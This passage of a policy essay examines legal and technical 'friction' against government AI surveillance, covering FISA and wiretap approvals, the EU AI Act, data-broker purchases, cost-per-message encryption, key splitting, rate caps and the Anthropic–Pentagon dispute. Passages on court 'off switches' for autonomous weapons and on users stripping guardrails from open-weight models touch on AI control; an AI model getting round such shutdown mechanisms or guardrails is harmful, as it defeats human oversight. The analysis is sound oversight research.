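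Nuclear inspectors know roughly how much uranium makes a bomb, but nobody knows in advance how many untracked chips would be too many, or which training run will produce a dangerous model. Barnett therefore recommends acting early, with measures such as tracking chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated and requiring developers to report what their models can do. But without a known threshold, governments also have no clear way to tell whether a restriction is unnecessary.

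Even if Barnett's plan succeeded, it would do little about the uses of AI that capability friction targets, because it would let everyone keep running existing models. Those models can already read letters and recognise faces, so the interior ministry that wanted to identify 40,000 demonstrators would not have to train a new one.

Repurposing software also takes much less time than repurposing uranium. The IAEA estimates that turning low-enriched uranium into bomb parts takes at least three months. A benefits agency that uses a model to look for errors in claims could change the model's instructions and have it looking for government critics in the same files within hours. Inspectors who counted the agency's chips would not detect the change, because the number of chips would be the same.

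Counting chips could still help against surveillance of a whole population. Patel's scheme for watching every American camera would process 10 billion tokens a second, which would take very large data centres that outsiders could probably detect. But a government could analyse the files of a thousand opposition activists with only a few chips. Like the labour bottleneck, a shortage of chips would protect the general public better than the people a government most wants to watch.

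Data may be a better counterpart to the uranium stockpile. An agency can need months to connect cameras or combine tax, travel and health records, but once it has done so, new searches take hours. A legislature can also find out which databases the agency has joined. A limit on joining databases would therefore give reviewers more time than a limit on searching them.

### Time for other states and time for citizens

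Arms control gives other states time to respond, and they don't need the permission of the state they are watching. The governments watching Iran, for example, had satellites, spies, sanctions and armed forces. Capability friction is meant to give time to a state's own citizens, whose courts and legislatures often depend on the executive for information. An agency can classify the records that a judge needs to see, and a government often decides whether its domestic reviewers may look at a secret programme. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an accused state can't vote on its own inspection.

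AI arms control could widen this gap. Barnett warns that states may refuse to let foreign inspectors track chips in sensitive military data centres, and their own citizens would have even less chance of seeing inside. Barnett also favours selling small customers remote access to chips instead of the chips themselves, so that the hardware stays in a few large centres. That would make AI development easier to monitor, but would also make it easier for a government to cut off its critics' access to AI.

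Domestic reviewers have some advantages over foreign ones. A court can order an official to stop, and voters can replace a government without a war. A legislature could strengthen domestic review by adapting the challenge inspection used in arms control. An inspector appointed by a judge could demand an agency's AI records, and the agency would have five days to hide informants' names and other genuine secrets. The inspection would go ahead unless a court stopped it. Most importantly, the agency's systems would have to send the court a sealed copy of every log entry as they recorded it, because the agency could delete its own copy within minutes of receiving the demand.

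## Laws that require permission before a capability is used

A permission rule requires an agency to ask before it uses a capability, so the agency has to start the review rather than the people affected. An inspector can discover misuse after it has happened. In March 2025, Venezuelans facing deportation had to find a judge in the middle of the night. Under a permission rule, the government would have had to bring its evidence to a judge and wait for an answer.

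A law that requires permission must specify who applies, what they must show, who decides, how long approval lasts and what officials may do in an emergency. The table shows how US law sets these terms for criminal wiretaps and foreign intelligence surveillance, and how the EU's AI Act sets them for live biometric identification, such as cameras that compare passing faces with a police watchlist.

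| | Criminal wiretap | Foreign intelligence surveillance | Live biometric identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | A prosecutor, with a senior official's approval | The Justice Department, with the attorney general's approval | The police |
| What they must show | Probable cause of a listed crime, and that other methods have failed, would probably fail or are too dangerous | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | Strict necessity for one of three purposes |
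| Who decides | A federal or state judge | A judge of a special court | A court or independent authority |
| How long approval lasts | Up to 30 days, renewable | Usually up to 90 days for an American, renewable | As long as each approval allows |
| In an emergency | Start, then apply within 48 hours | Start, then apply within 7 days | Start, then apply within 24 hours |

### Why ordinary methods will not do

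Under the wiretap rules Congress wrote in 1968, police can get a wiretap without first trying every other method, although people often describe the rules as requiring that. An agent investigating a drug ring can write in the application that the suspects would notice anyone following them and that no informant can get near the leaders. A judge may accept this explanation even if nobody has tried either method.

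The judge also orders agents to avoid recording irrelevant conversations. People named in the order normally learn of it within 90 days after it ends, and defendants can then challenge it in court.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* counts 1,735 authorised wiretaps and 1,242 extensions. One wiretap in a California drug case ran for 330 days because a judge extended the order ten times. The average wiretap cost almost $93,000, which gives agencies their own reason to use wiretaps sparingly. Software that listens to and summarises calls would remove some of that expense and leave the judge as the main restraint.

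A legislature could apply the same test to AI by requiring an agency to explain why its staff cannot do a job without it. But the test would weaken over time, because an agency that had already dismissed its analysts could truthfully say that the manual method would fail.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 set up a special court to approve spying inside the United States. Its judges sit in secret and usually hear only the government's side. Most targets never find out, so the judge's decision may be the only outside review of their case.

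### Live face recognition in Europe

Article 5 of the AI Act has restricted police use of live biometric identification in public places since February 2025. Police may use it only to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes.

Even then, the national parliament must first pass a law allowing such use, and this law can allow less than the Act does. Until parliament passes it, the ban stays in place and protects the public. The police force must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. A court or independent authority must then approve each use and limit its duration, its area and the people police may look for.

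The ban covers only live identification. To stop police from evading it, the Act also counts a search made shortly after filming as live, but a search of last week's footage falls under a looser rule. That rule lets police ask for approval up to 48 hours after the search begins, and requires none for the first identification of a suspect. It also forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, which would probably stop the interior ministry that wanted to identify 40,000 demonstrators. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes.

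Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match found by the software until at least two trained people have separately confirmed it. If the ministry had to follow this rule and each check took a minute, checking 40,000 faces twice would take 1,333 hours, or just over three working days for 50 analysts. That restores some of the labour bottleneck, but the court in that example needed ten days. EU or national law can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, so the exception covers many of the agencies whose mistakes could lead to someone being detained.

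Article 14(5) and the rule on recorded footage were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date for stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the technical standards and certifying bodies were not ready. The ban on live identification remained in force, but the safeguards for other biometric searches will apply 16 months late, and police do not have to stop those searches in the meantime.

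### Permission to buy

Agencies buy much of their AI from companies, so a legislature can also require them to get permission before they buy it. In *Creating (positive) friction in AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells argues that public bodies adopt AI too readily because everyone involved treats it as inevitable. He would prefer an independent authority that licenses public bodies to use AI. He concedes that there is no political will for this, so he proposes a structured debate in and around the body that wants to buy the AI as the second-best option.

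Suppose a benefits office wants software to pick out claims for fraud checks. Under this proposal, the office would first ask whether a simpler tool or no AI at all could do the job nearly as well, much as a wiretap applicant must explain why ordinary methods won't work. It would also ask whether it wants AI only because money is available for AI and not for clerks, and whether faster checks would just move the backlog to the staff who hear appeals. A bad enough answer could stop the project. If the project went ahead, outside monitors like those who already watch some large construction projects could follow the contract.

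These questions would probably catch many careless purchases. They would do less to stop a government determined to buy, because the office would be judging its own application. The licensing authority that Sanchez-Graells prefers would not have this weakness.

In April 2025, by contrast, the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to adopt AI faster, buy it more efficiently and remove bureaucratic obstacles. Its guidance still requires an agency to test an AI system and assess its likely effects before deploying it for a "high-impact" purpose, which includes many police uses. But the agency's own chief AI officer can waive these requirements, and they do not apply to national security systems.

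The White House approach makes sense for software that answers routine letters. It is riskier for software that selects people for investigation, because the person who can waive the safeguards works for the agency that wants the system.

### What a high approval rate means

Judges almost never refuse wiretap applications. In 2015 they denied none of 4,148, which The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) cited as evidence that judges overwhelmingly defer to the police.

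The FISA court has a similar reputation, but its approval rate depends on whether one counts proposed or final applications. The government must normally send the court a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. If the court raises doubts, the government can change or withdraw the proposal before filing a final version. The Department of Justice (2026) reported both counts to Congress for 2025. The court granted 157 of 257 proposed applications unchanged, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three outright, so it changed or refused 39 percent of them. It approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance and modified only eight.

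The higher figure is better evidence of how much work the court does, although it counts a corrected date the same as a substantial new limit on the surveillance. Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court denied 26 applications in full and 50 in part in 2017, compared with 21 in the previous four decades. Part of the increase probably comes from counting proposals that earlier totals left out.

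Even an accurate approval rate cannot show whether review is strict, because it leaves out the applications that officials decided not to make. For example, police in two countries might each consider 1,000 wiretaps and lack good evidence for 200 of them.

| | Careful police, strict judge | Careless police, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Weak applications that police drop | 190 | 0 |
| Applications that police file | 810 | 1,000 |
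| Applications that the judge refuses | 10 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 98.8% | 99% |
| Wiretaps approved on weak evidence | 0 | 190 |

The approval rates are almost the same, but in the second country the police listen to 190 people without good reason. The strict judge may also cause the low refusal rate, since police who expect a refusal have little reason to apply.

An auditor can tell the two countries apart by comparing approved applications with the evidence behind them. The FISA court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in them. In a later sample of 29 other applications, the inspector general found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all 25 for which the FBI still had the supporting file. The department judged only a handful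 of these errors serious, but a judge who hears only one side can't easily notice what that side has left out.

AI could also overwhelm the judges. Preparing an application takes agents and lawyers many hours, which discourages weak applications. If software wrote them and the FISA court received a hundred times as many, its 11 judges would each face about 2,300 a year, or nine every working day, on top of the ordinary cases they hear in their home courts. Approval could become routine without any change in the law or in the judges' principles.

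### Emergency exceptions

An agency that has to wait for permission during a kidnapping may be too late to save the victim, so each of the surveillance laws above lets officials start surveillance in an emergency and apply for permission afterwards. This exception tends to grow. In 1978, for example, FISA gave the government 24 hours to apply after starting emergency surveillance, and Congress extended this to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008.

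Officials can also declare emergencies that do not exist. Between 2003 and 2006 the FBI sent telephone companies more than 700 "exigent letters", which demanded customers' records at once and often promised that a subpoena would follow. The inspector general later found that some of the letters were sent when there was no emergency and that many of the promised subpoenas were not on their way.

FISA places some limits on emergency surveillance. The attorney general must personally approve it or delegate the decision to one of a few senior officials, and the government must tell a judge when the surveillance starts. If the court later refuses permission, the surveillance must stop, and the government generally cannot use what it learned except to prevent death or serious injury.

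The AI Act sets a shorter deadline for the police request but none for the court's answer. Police could declare an emergency, scan a demonstration for three hours and send the request the next morning. If the court refused, they would have to delete the data and the results, but they might already have arrested people based on the scan.

A legislature could let police start the search at once but forbid them to share names with anyone else until a duty judge has ruled. In a kidnapping, the law would have to let police give the name to the search team.

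### Lawful ways around the judge

An agency doesn't need to declare an emergency if another law lets it get similar information without a judge. The FBI can demand some phone, bank and credit records by sending a national security letter, which no court has to approve. By the Department of Justice's count, the FBI made about 29,200 such requests in 2025, or 115 for every final application to the FISA court for surveillance or a search. These letters don't give the FBI the content of messages, but software can combine records of whom a person calls and pays to reveal a great deal.

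Under Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, the FISA court approves general procedures for a surveillance programme, usually once a year, instead of approving each target. Agencies then choose foreign targets abroad. If an American writes to a target, the agencies may collect the message and later search for it using the American's name. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), which argues for a warrant rule, notes that the government's watchdog was unconvinced in 2023 that these searches were nearly as valuable as the programme as a whole. A federal trial court ruled in 2025 that these searches require a warrant, but the FISA court has taken a different view.

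Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026. Collection continues because the court's existing approvals run until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). A legislature that relies on an expiry date to force a review therefore has to make approvals under the law expire when the law does.

### Buying data that would otherwise need a warrant

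The main way to avoid needing a warrant is to buy the data. A 1986 law forbids phone and internet companies from selling certain customer records to the government, but it does not cover data brokers, which barely existed then. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole* (2026) describes how a company that cannot sell records to an agency can sell them to a broker, which then sells them to the agency. Brokers also get location data from phone apps. *Carpenter* requires a warrant for phone location records, but government lawyers read it as applying only when the government compels a company to hand them over.

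The Brennan Center lists the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Defense and the Internal Revenue Service among the reported buyers of location data. Some of the data the Defense Department bought came from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users worldwide. In March 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, confirmed to senators that the FBI buys such data and said it had produced "valuable intelligence", according to The Washington Times (2026). His predecessor had given Congress a different account in 2023.

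Defenders of the practice, including Senator Tom Cotton, think the FBI should be free to buy data that is on open sale. The Brennan Center replies that an advertiser cannot arrest, deport or tax anyone, and that the Fourth Amendment binds only the government. The reply is good when the agency is following people whose movements it would otherwise need a warrant to trace. It is weaker for business directories and other records that nobody expects to be private, so a ban has to specify which data it covers.

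The Brennan Center also argues that opponents have produced no evidence that getting warrants harmed public safety. But agencies disclose so little about the data they buy that outsiders can hardly judge what it contributes either. US intelligence agencies published their first report on their data purchases in September 2026. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) argues that Congress should require federal police agencies to do the same.

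The warrant rule depends on how the government gets the information, and the AI Act's strictest rule depends on when police run the search. A legislature could avoid the gaps these rules leave by requiring permission to obtain a given result, such as a record of one person's movements over a week, whether the agency compelled, bought or inferred it. Such a rule would be harder to draft and would restrict some harmless analysis.

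### Bills to close the gap

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act passed the House in 2024 but did not become law. Its sponsors have since put similar language into several other measures.

The broadest is the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill that two Democrats and two Republicans introduced on 12 March and that went to the Judiciary Committee. According to a summary from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, it would renew Section 702 for four years, require a warrant to look at Americans' data collected under that section except in emergencies, and ban the federal government from buying Americans' data. Agencies could still get the data with whichever warrant, court order or subpoena the law requires. Senator Mike Lee, one of the bill's sponsors, leads a separate bill that would also restrict purchases, and BillTrack50 lists that bill on the Senate's calendar.

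On 13 May the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 25 to add a narrower ban to a spending bill, with four Republicans joining 28 Democrats, according to the vote list in Demand Progress' *House Committee Advances Privacy Protections Against Data Brokers* (2026). The amendment would stop the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Marshals Service and the firearms bureau from spending money on the personal data of people in the United States, according to the Office of Rep. Adriano Espaillat's *Espaillat, Lofgren, and Wyden Lead Congressional Efforts to Close Data Broker Loophole* (2026). It leaves out immigration agencies and the military, and Congress would have to renew it because it applies to only one year's funding. The committee sent the spending bill to the full House two days after the vote.

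Attempts to attach reforms to the renewal of Section 702 have been less successful. In April Representative Warren Davidson proposed adding a ban on data purchases, but the House Rules Committee rejected several bipartisan amendments that would have required warrants, as Fox News reported. The House then passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026) reports that the bill would increase criminal penalties for abuse and require the FBI to write a statement for its searches about Americans. The bill did not become law before Section 702 expired.

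States can regulate data brokers instead, but they have to enforce the rules. Maryland has one of the strictest privacy laws in the country. *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports allegations that brokers break that law by selling data to police and immigration agencies.

Any ban would also have to cover the purchase of answers derived from the data. A company could keep the location data, run an agency's question through its own AI model and sell only the resulting list of names. If a statute regulated only the transfer of data, the agency could learn the same facts without buying the records.

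Supporters of Section 702 want to renew it before Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in November, take control in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Representative Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to lead the House Intelligence Committee, also wants it renewed this year because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden, who opposes renewal without major reforms, told Sledge in November that he had never felt so close to achieving them.

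## Technical limits on speed, cost and sole control

A permission rule works only if officials obey it, because a statute can't stop a computer from running a search. Engineers can instead build a limit into the system, so that even an official who ignores the law can't search quickly, cheaply or alone.

Ohm and Frankle's *Desirable Inefficiency* (2018) examines systems deliberately designed to be slow or wasteful. Such a system solves both a basic technical problem, such as matching buyers of shares with sellers, and a problem involving a human value that engineers can't reduce to numbers, such as fairness to traders. Anyone who considered only the technical problem would think the design pointlessly inefficient.

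One example is IEX, an American stock exchange that sends every order through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre. The 350-microsecond delay gives the exchange time to update its prices before the fastest traders can exploit the old ones. High-frequency traders object that IEX is the one acting unfairly. Another example is the iPhone, which locks for longer after repeated wrong passcodes. An owner who mistypes the code loses little time, but a thief limited to one guess an hour would need 114 years to try all million six-digit codes.

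Ohm and Frankle find that engineers add waste when an efficient design would fail to protect a value that they can't write into the code. Programmers can't write a reliable test for whether someone is a thief, but thieves have to guess at a password far more often than owners, so slowing every guess mostly affects thieves. Regulators can also lengthen or shorten a delay, whereas a ban is either on or off. Ohm and Frankle suggest making some services respond as slowly as if their servers were on Mars. An hour's delay on face recognition, for example, could stop a predator from identifying a child at a playground and using the child's name to win their trust.

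The same delay would do little to protect people at a demonstration. An interior ministry that wanted to identify 40,000 demonstrators could submit every face at once and receive every name an hour later. Mass surveillance differs from an ordinary investigation mainly in the number of searches, so a limit on it has to make each search expensive or cap the number of searches.

### A price for every message

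In 1993 the US government proposed a key escrow system built around a device called the Clipper chip. Every encrypted communication would carry a copy of its key, locked with another key known to the government. As Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, a government wiretapper could then easily read the communication, however strong the encryption was. The system would have placed no technical limit on how many communications the government could read.

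In The CyberWire's *Crypto crumple zones* (2018), the computer scientists Charles Wright and Mayank Varia explain an alternative they proposed that year. An encryption key is a long random number, usually with too many possible values for anyone to try them all. Wright and Varia would reduce the number of possible values until a state could find the key by brute force, at a high cost in electricity. Each additional bit (binary digit) doubles the number of possible keys and therefore the cost of searching them. At 2018 prices, searching every possible 60-bit key would cost about $1,000, and every 70-bit key about $1 million. Each message has its own key, so the state would have to pay again for each message.

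That price alone would not deter criminals, because a thief would spend $1,000 to read a message worth $10,000. Wright and Varia therefore add a much harder "gatekeeper" puzzle that anyone must solve before attempting any message. They estimate that solving it could cost between $150 million and $2 billion. Varia told GCN (2018) that they would replace this puzzle perhaps every year or two.

The total cost is C = I + M × n, where I is the entry cost, M is the price per message and n is the number of messages. The table uses the lowest entry cost and $1,000 per message.

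| Messages opened | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | $150,001,000 |
| 1,000 | $151 million |
| 1 million | $1.15 billion |
| 1 billion | $1 trillion |

The entry cost keeps out criminals, and the price per message makes the state choose its targets. Designers could also set a high price for each phone and a low one for each message on it, so that police with a good reason to search a phone could read everything on it.

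Wright and Varia's second proposal, *A Cryptographic Airbag for Metadata* (2018), covers records of who called whom, which phone companies often have to hand over. The company would encrypt each record with a separate 53-bit key that would cost $8 to break. An encrypted index would let investigators pay to find one person's records without opening everyone else's. Monitoring someone who makes 100 calls a month would cost about $10,000 a year, and monitoring 300 million Americans would cost $2.88 trillion a year.

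The message scheme's weaker keys would give the state access it now lacks, because many messaging services already use encryption it can't break at any price. Wright presents the scheme as a fallback in case governments try to ban strong encryption, and Varia accepts that society may reject it. The records proposal, by contrast, would take away cheap access that the state already has, which makes it the better example of capability friction.

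It could also replace the cost of human readers. If banks encrypted each of the four million suspicious transaction reports that FinCEN receives in a year with its own key, and each key cost $8 to break, opening them all would cost $32 million, about as much as having agents read them. The treasury couldn't refund this cost as it could a fee, because the money would have been spent on electricity.

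Wright concedes that the message scheme offers little protection against a ruler like North Korea's, who could spend whatever it took to find critics. It may also fail to protect candidates for high office, because their messages could be worth more than they cost to read. This is a serious weakness for democratic review, which depends on a government's opponents being able to organise.

Griffy (2019) warns in *Crumpled and Abraded Encryption* that the original gatekeeper is also difficult to analyse and could contain a backdoor, which might let someone avoid the entry cost. Griffy designed a replacement and built a trial version of the price-per-message scheme for an email server.

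### Splitting a key among several people

A price limits how much a state can do, but one official may still be able to decide to pay it. To prevent that, engineers can split a key into n shares and require any k of them to unlock a database or start a system.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a standard method for splitting a key among several holders in 1979. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders must be able to recover it. The designer draws the line y = 7 + 4x, which crosses the vertical axis at 7, and gives each holder one point on it: (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). If the first and third holders combine their points, they find that the line rises by 8 over two steps, or 4 per step. Going back one step from 11 gives them the key, 7. A holder with only one point can draw lines through it that cross the axis at any height, and so can't tell which key is right. Real systems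 use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. If three holders are required, the designer uses a parabola, because it takes three points to fix one.

The choice of k and n affects both abuse and legitimate use. Suppose each holder, acting independently, would approve one in ten abusive requests and be unreachable for one in ten legitimate ones.

| Who must agree | Abusive requests that succeed | Legitimate requests that succeed |
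|---|---|---|
| One official | 10% | 90% |
| 3 of 5 holders | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 5 of 5 holders | 0.001% | 59% |

A rule that requires three of five keyholders to agree is better on both counts than relying on one official. But if the president appoints three of the five and they always vote together, the rule protects the public no better than a single official. The US government planned to split the Clipper keys between the Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, both part of the executive branch. A judge and an opposition legislator would have been more independent. The system should also use a new key for each case, because anyone who sees a complete key can keep it.

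*Key Escrow without Escrow Agents* (Blaze, 1996) proposes a way for people to recover their own archived data by giving shares of the key to strangers. Software would split the key into, for example, 5,000 shares, send them to randomly chosen computers across the internet and destroy the list of recipients. Any 500 shares would be enough to rebuild the key. Since nobody would know who held the shares, anyone who wanted the key would have to broadcast a request. Each share could carry an instruction to wait a week before responding, so that the owner had time to object. In an emergency, police could appeal on television for holders to ignore the delay.

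Blaze's proposal was not entirely serious, but it would help reviewers. Nobody could make a secret request, so the review window would open as soon as the state asked. The publicity would also warn suspects, so the scheme would not suit investigations that have to stay secret.

The low threshold is a weakness because, after a terrorist attack, a tenth of the holders might release their shares for almost any suspect, and the rest could not prevent it. Blaze suggested a low threshold because many of the computers would disappear or fail over time. If designers raised the threshold to 1,500 and half the computers later disappeared, 60 percent of the remaining holders would have to agree.

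### Caps and off switches

A rate limit caps how many times a state can use a system in a given period. The number of people the state can affect before a court rules is therefore at most the daily cap multiplied by the review time in days. With a cap of 100 face searches a day and a court that needs ten days, the interior ministry could identify at most 1,000 of the 40,000 demonstrators before the ruling. Without a cap, it would identify all of them in six hours.

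A cap on searches would rarely delay police looking for a kidnapped child, because they need only a few searches immediately. But it would do little to protect the organisers of a demonstration, because a ministry would search for them first. The cap would also have to cover the whole government, or the ministry could divide its searches among a dozen agencies.

Outsiders can enforce a cap only if they can count the uses. *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (2021) proposes a public log of intercepts of encrypted messages. The state could not intercept a device's messages without adding an entry to the log, and each entry would cover only one device, so the public would notice an attempt at mass surveillance. A board would check that every entry had a genuine warrant naming someone suspected of a serious crime, and would have the legal power to stop abuse.

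Courts could also have the power to shut down a system that is already running. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei worries that a fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse. He suggests giving a legal review panel or the courts an "off switch" for fully autonomous weapons. Developers could also train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight, much like models that refuse unlawful orders. Amodei would ban these weapons from domestic use.

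The essay doesn't specify how the switch would work. If the weapons ran until a court sent a stop signal, a commander could block the signal, or the court could act too late. In March 2025, two planes carrying detainees had already taken off when Judge Boasberg ordered a halt to the deportations. In South Korea, drones could have reached the National Assembly and prevented the vote that was supposed to stop them.

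Engineers could instead make the weapons shut down unless a court renewed their authorisation every day. A government that locked up the judges would then lose the use of its weapons within a day, though it could do a great deal of harm first. But a foreign enemy could disarm the country by bombing the court or cutting its communications. A legislature might therefore require daily renewal only for weapons inside the country, and rely on a stop signal for those facing a foreign enemy. It could also split the renewal key among several judges, so that no single judge could disarm the army.

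### How long the limits last

Falling prices gradually remove a cost barrier. Suppose mass use of a system costs F times what an agency is willing to pay, and the price falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the cost is F/gᵗ times that amount, so the barrier disappears when gᵗ equals F, which takes ln F / ln g years.

| Size of barrier (F) | Prices fall tenfold each year | Prices halve every 18 months |
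|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 year | 5 years |
| 100 | 2 years | 10 years |
| 1,000 | 3 years | 15 years |
| 1 million | 6 years | 30 years |

The tenfold rate is Patel's assumption about the price of AI, and the slower one is Wright's example for the price of computation. A puzzle that uses a fixed amount of computation should therefore last much longer than a barrier that depends on the price of AI. If an agency would pay $10 billion a year to monitor every American's calls, the $2.88 trillion price is 288 times what it would pay. That barrier would last about twelve years at the slower rate, but only two and a half at the tenfold rate.

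Designers could keep the price of opening new messages steady by adding one bit to the key every 18 months, but they couldn't do this for messages the state had already stored. A stored message that cost $1 million to open would cost about $1,000 after 15 years. Wright sees some benefit in this, because police could eventually afford to reopen old murder cases. But a later government could also afford to read what its critics wrote years earlier. The formula assumes a constant budget and a steady fall in prices, and a new method of solving the puzzles could suddenly remove the barrier.

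Withholding, by contrast, can last only until the state has a substitute, such as an open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A US agency that refused to run a Chinese model would therefore have to wait nearly six months for a substitute.

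Other estimates of the lag vary with the task and the test. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* estimates four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may be a better guide, since developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen.

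Three months is long enough for a court to consider a preliminary injunction, but too short for a typical federal appeal or most legislation. The state's wait may be shorter if another company will sell it an equally capable model, or longer if it needs to buy chips, install the substitute and test it.

The lag also matters only for tasks that need the newest models. Anyone can already download models that read letters, so withholding a new one would not delay a ministry that wanted to read its critics' mail. The lag matters for hacking because attackers and defenders keep improving, and a state restricted to open-weight models would stay months behind. Even there, the lag may be short. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. By June, Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that advances in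 open-weight models meant the question of who should have access no longer mattered.

### When the state owns the machine

The main objection to technical limits is that a state can remove them from machines it owns. An administrator could delete a rate limit from a ministry's software in minutes. Users can also remove the guardrails that developers build into open-weight models, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out.

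Pluralistic's *The Best Defense Against Rubber-Hose Cryptanalysis* (2022) argues that technology can't replace the rule of law. Technical arguments and business lobbying failed to persuade the US government to lift its restrictions on publishing encryption methods. Campaigners won through a lawsuit, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, which established that the First Amendment protects computer code as speech.

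The Nation's *The Key to Ending Mass Surveillance?* argues the opposite, that encryption protects liberty better than law does. It finds no proven case in which a law permanently ended a productive, cost-effective foreign surveillance capability on human rights or constitutional grounds. *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* points out that legal reform also usually arrives late and leaves the government with the data it has already collected.

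Both sides have good evidence, and which is right in a given case depends largely on who controls the part of the system that enforces the limit.

| Where the limit is | How the state could get past it | Who would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| A setting in the ministry's own software | Change the setting | Perhaps nobody outside the ministry |
| Records that a phone company encrypts | Pay to break each key, or force the company to stop encrypting | The company, if the state used force |
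| Key shares that outsiders hold | Persuade, threaten or hack enough holders | Some of the holders |
| Weapons that need a court's daily renewal | Modify the weapons | The engineers who do the work |

Supporters of technical limits reply that removing one takes time and leaves evidence. A 2016 dispute over an iPhone partly supports them. San Bernardino County in California owned the phone and had issued it to an employee who took part in killing 14 people in December 2015. The county agreed to a search, but the FBI could not guess the passcode freely because the phone imposed delays after wrong guesses and might erase its data. On 16 February a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove these obstacles. Apple refused, and the two sides argued in court and in the press for almost six weeks. The FBI then announced that it had opened the phone with help from an outside party.

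The limit had delayed the FBI for nearly four months, even though a public body owned the phone and wanted it opened. The attempt to force Apple to remove the limit also started a national debate. But the FBI kept the successful method secret, so the public could not tell how easily it would work on other phones.

Wright and Varia's scheme should leave financial evidence, because police would struggle to hide the cost of monitoring someone for long, according to Boston University's *BU cryptography research cited in The Hill, other outlets*. This argument is more convincing for a police department than for an intelligence agency. The United States spends about $100 billion a year on intelligence, much of it on secret programmes, and the $150 million cost of the gatekeeper puzzle would be 0.15 percent of that.

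An agency can most easily remove a technical limit unnoticed when it controls both the machine and its records. If the system sends sealed logs to a court, as in the inspection scheme adapted from arms control, an official who disables a cap has to explain either the recorded change or a gap in the logs. A statute could make disabling the cap an offence in itself. A judge would then need to establish only who disabled it and when, without deciding whether each of 40,000 searches was justified.

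## When a supplier refuses a use: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A ministry can delete a limit from software it controls, so a company that wants to restrict how a state uses its AI has to set conditions before handing over the software. Some companies had already withheld face recognition from police. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without a human decision. The department then declared the company a risk to national security, and two courts disagreed about whether it could do so.

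### From a contract to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the largely undisputed history. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than the public. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but their terms had always prohibited the two uses that later caused the dispute.

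In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on fully autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company believed that AI changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", which is the same argument about lost labour limits.

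On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Amodei and the department's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, kept exchanging drafts. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of military work, or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

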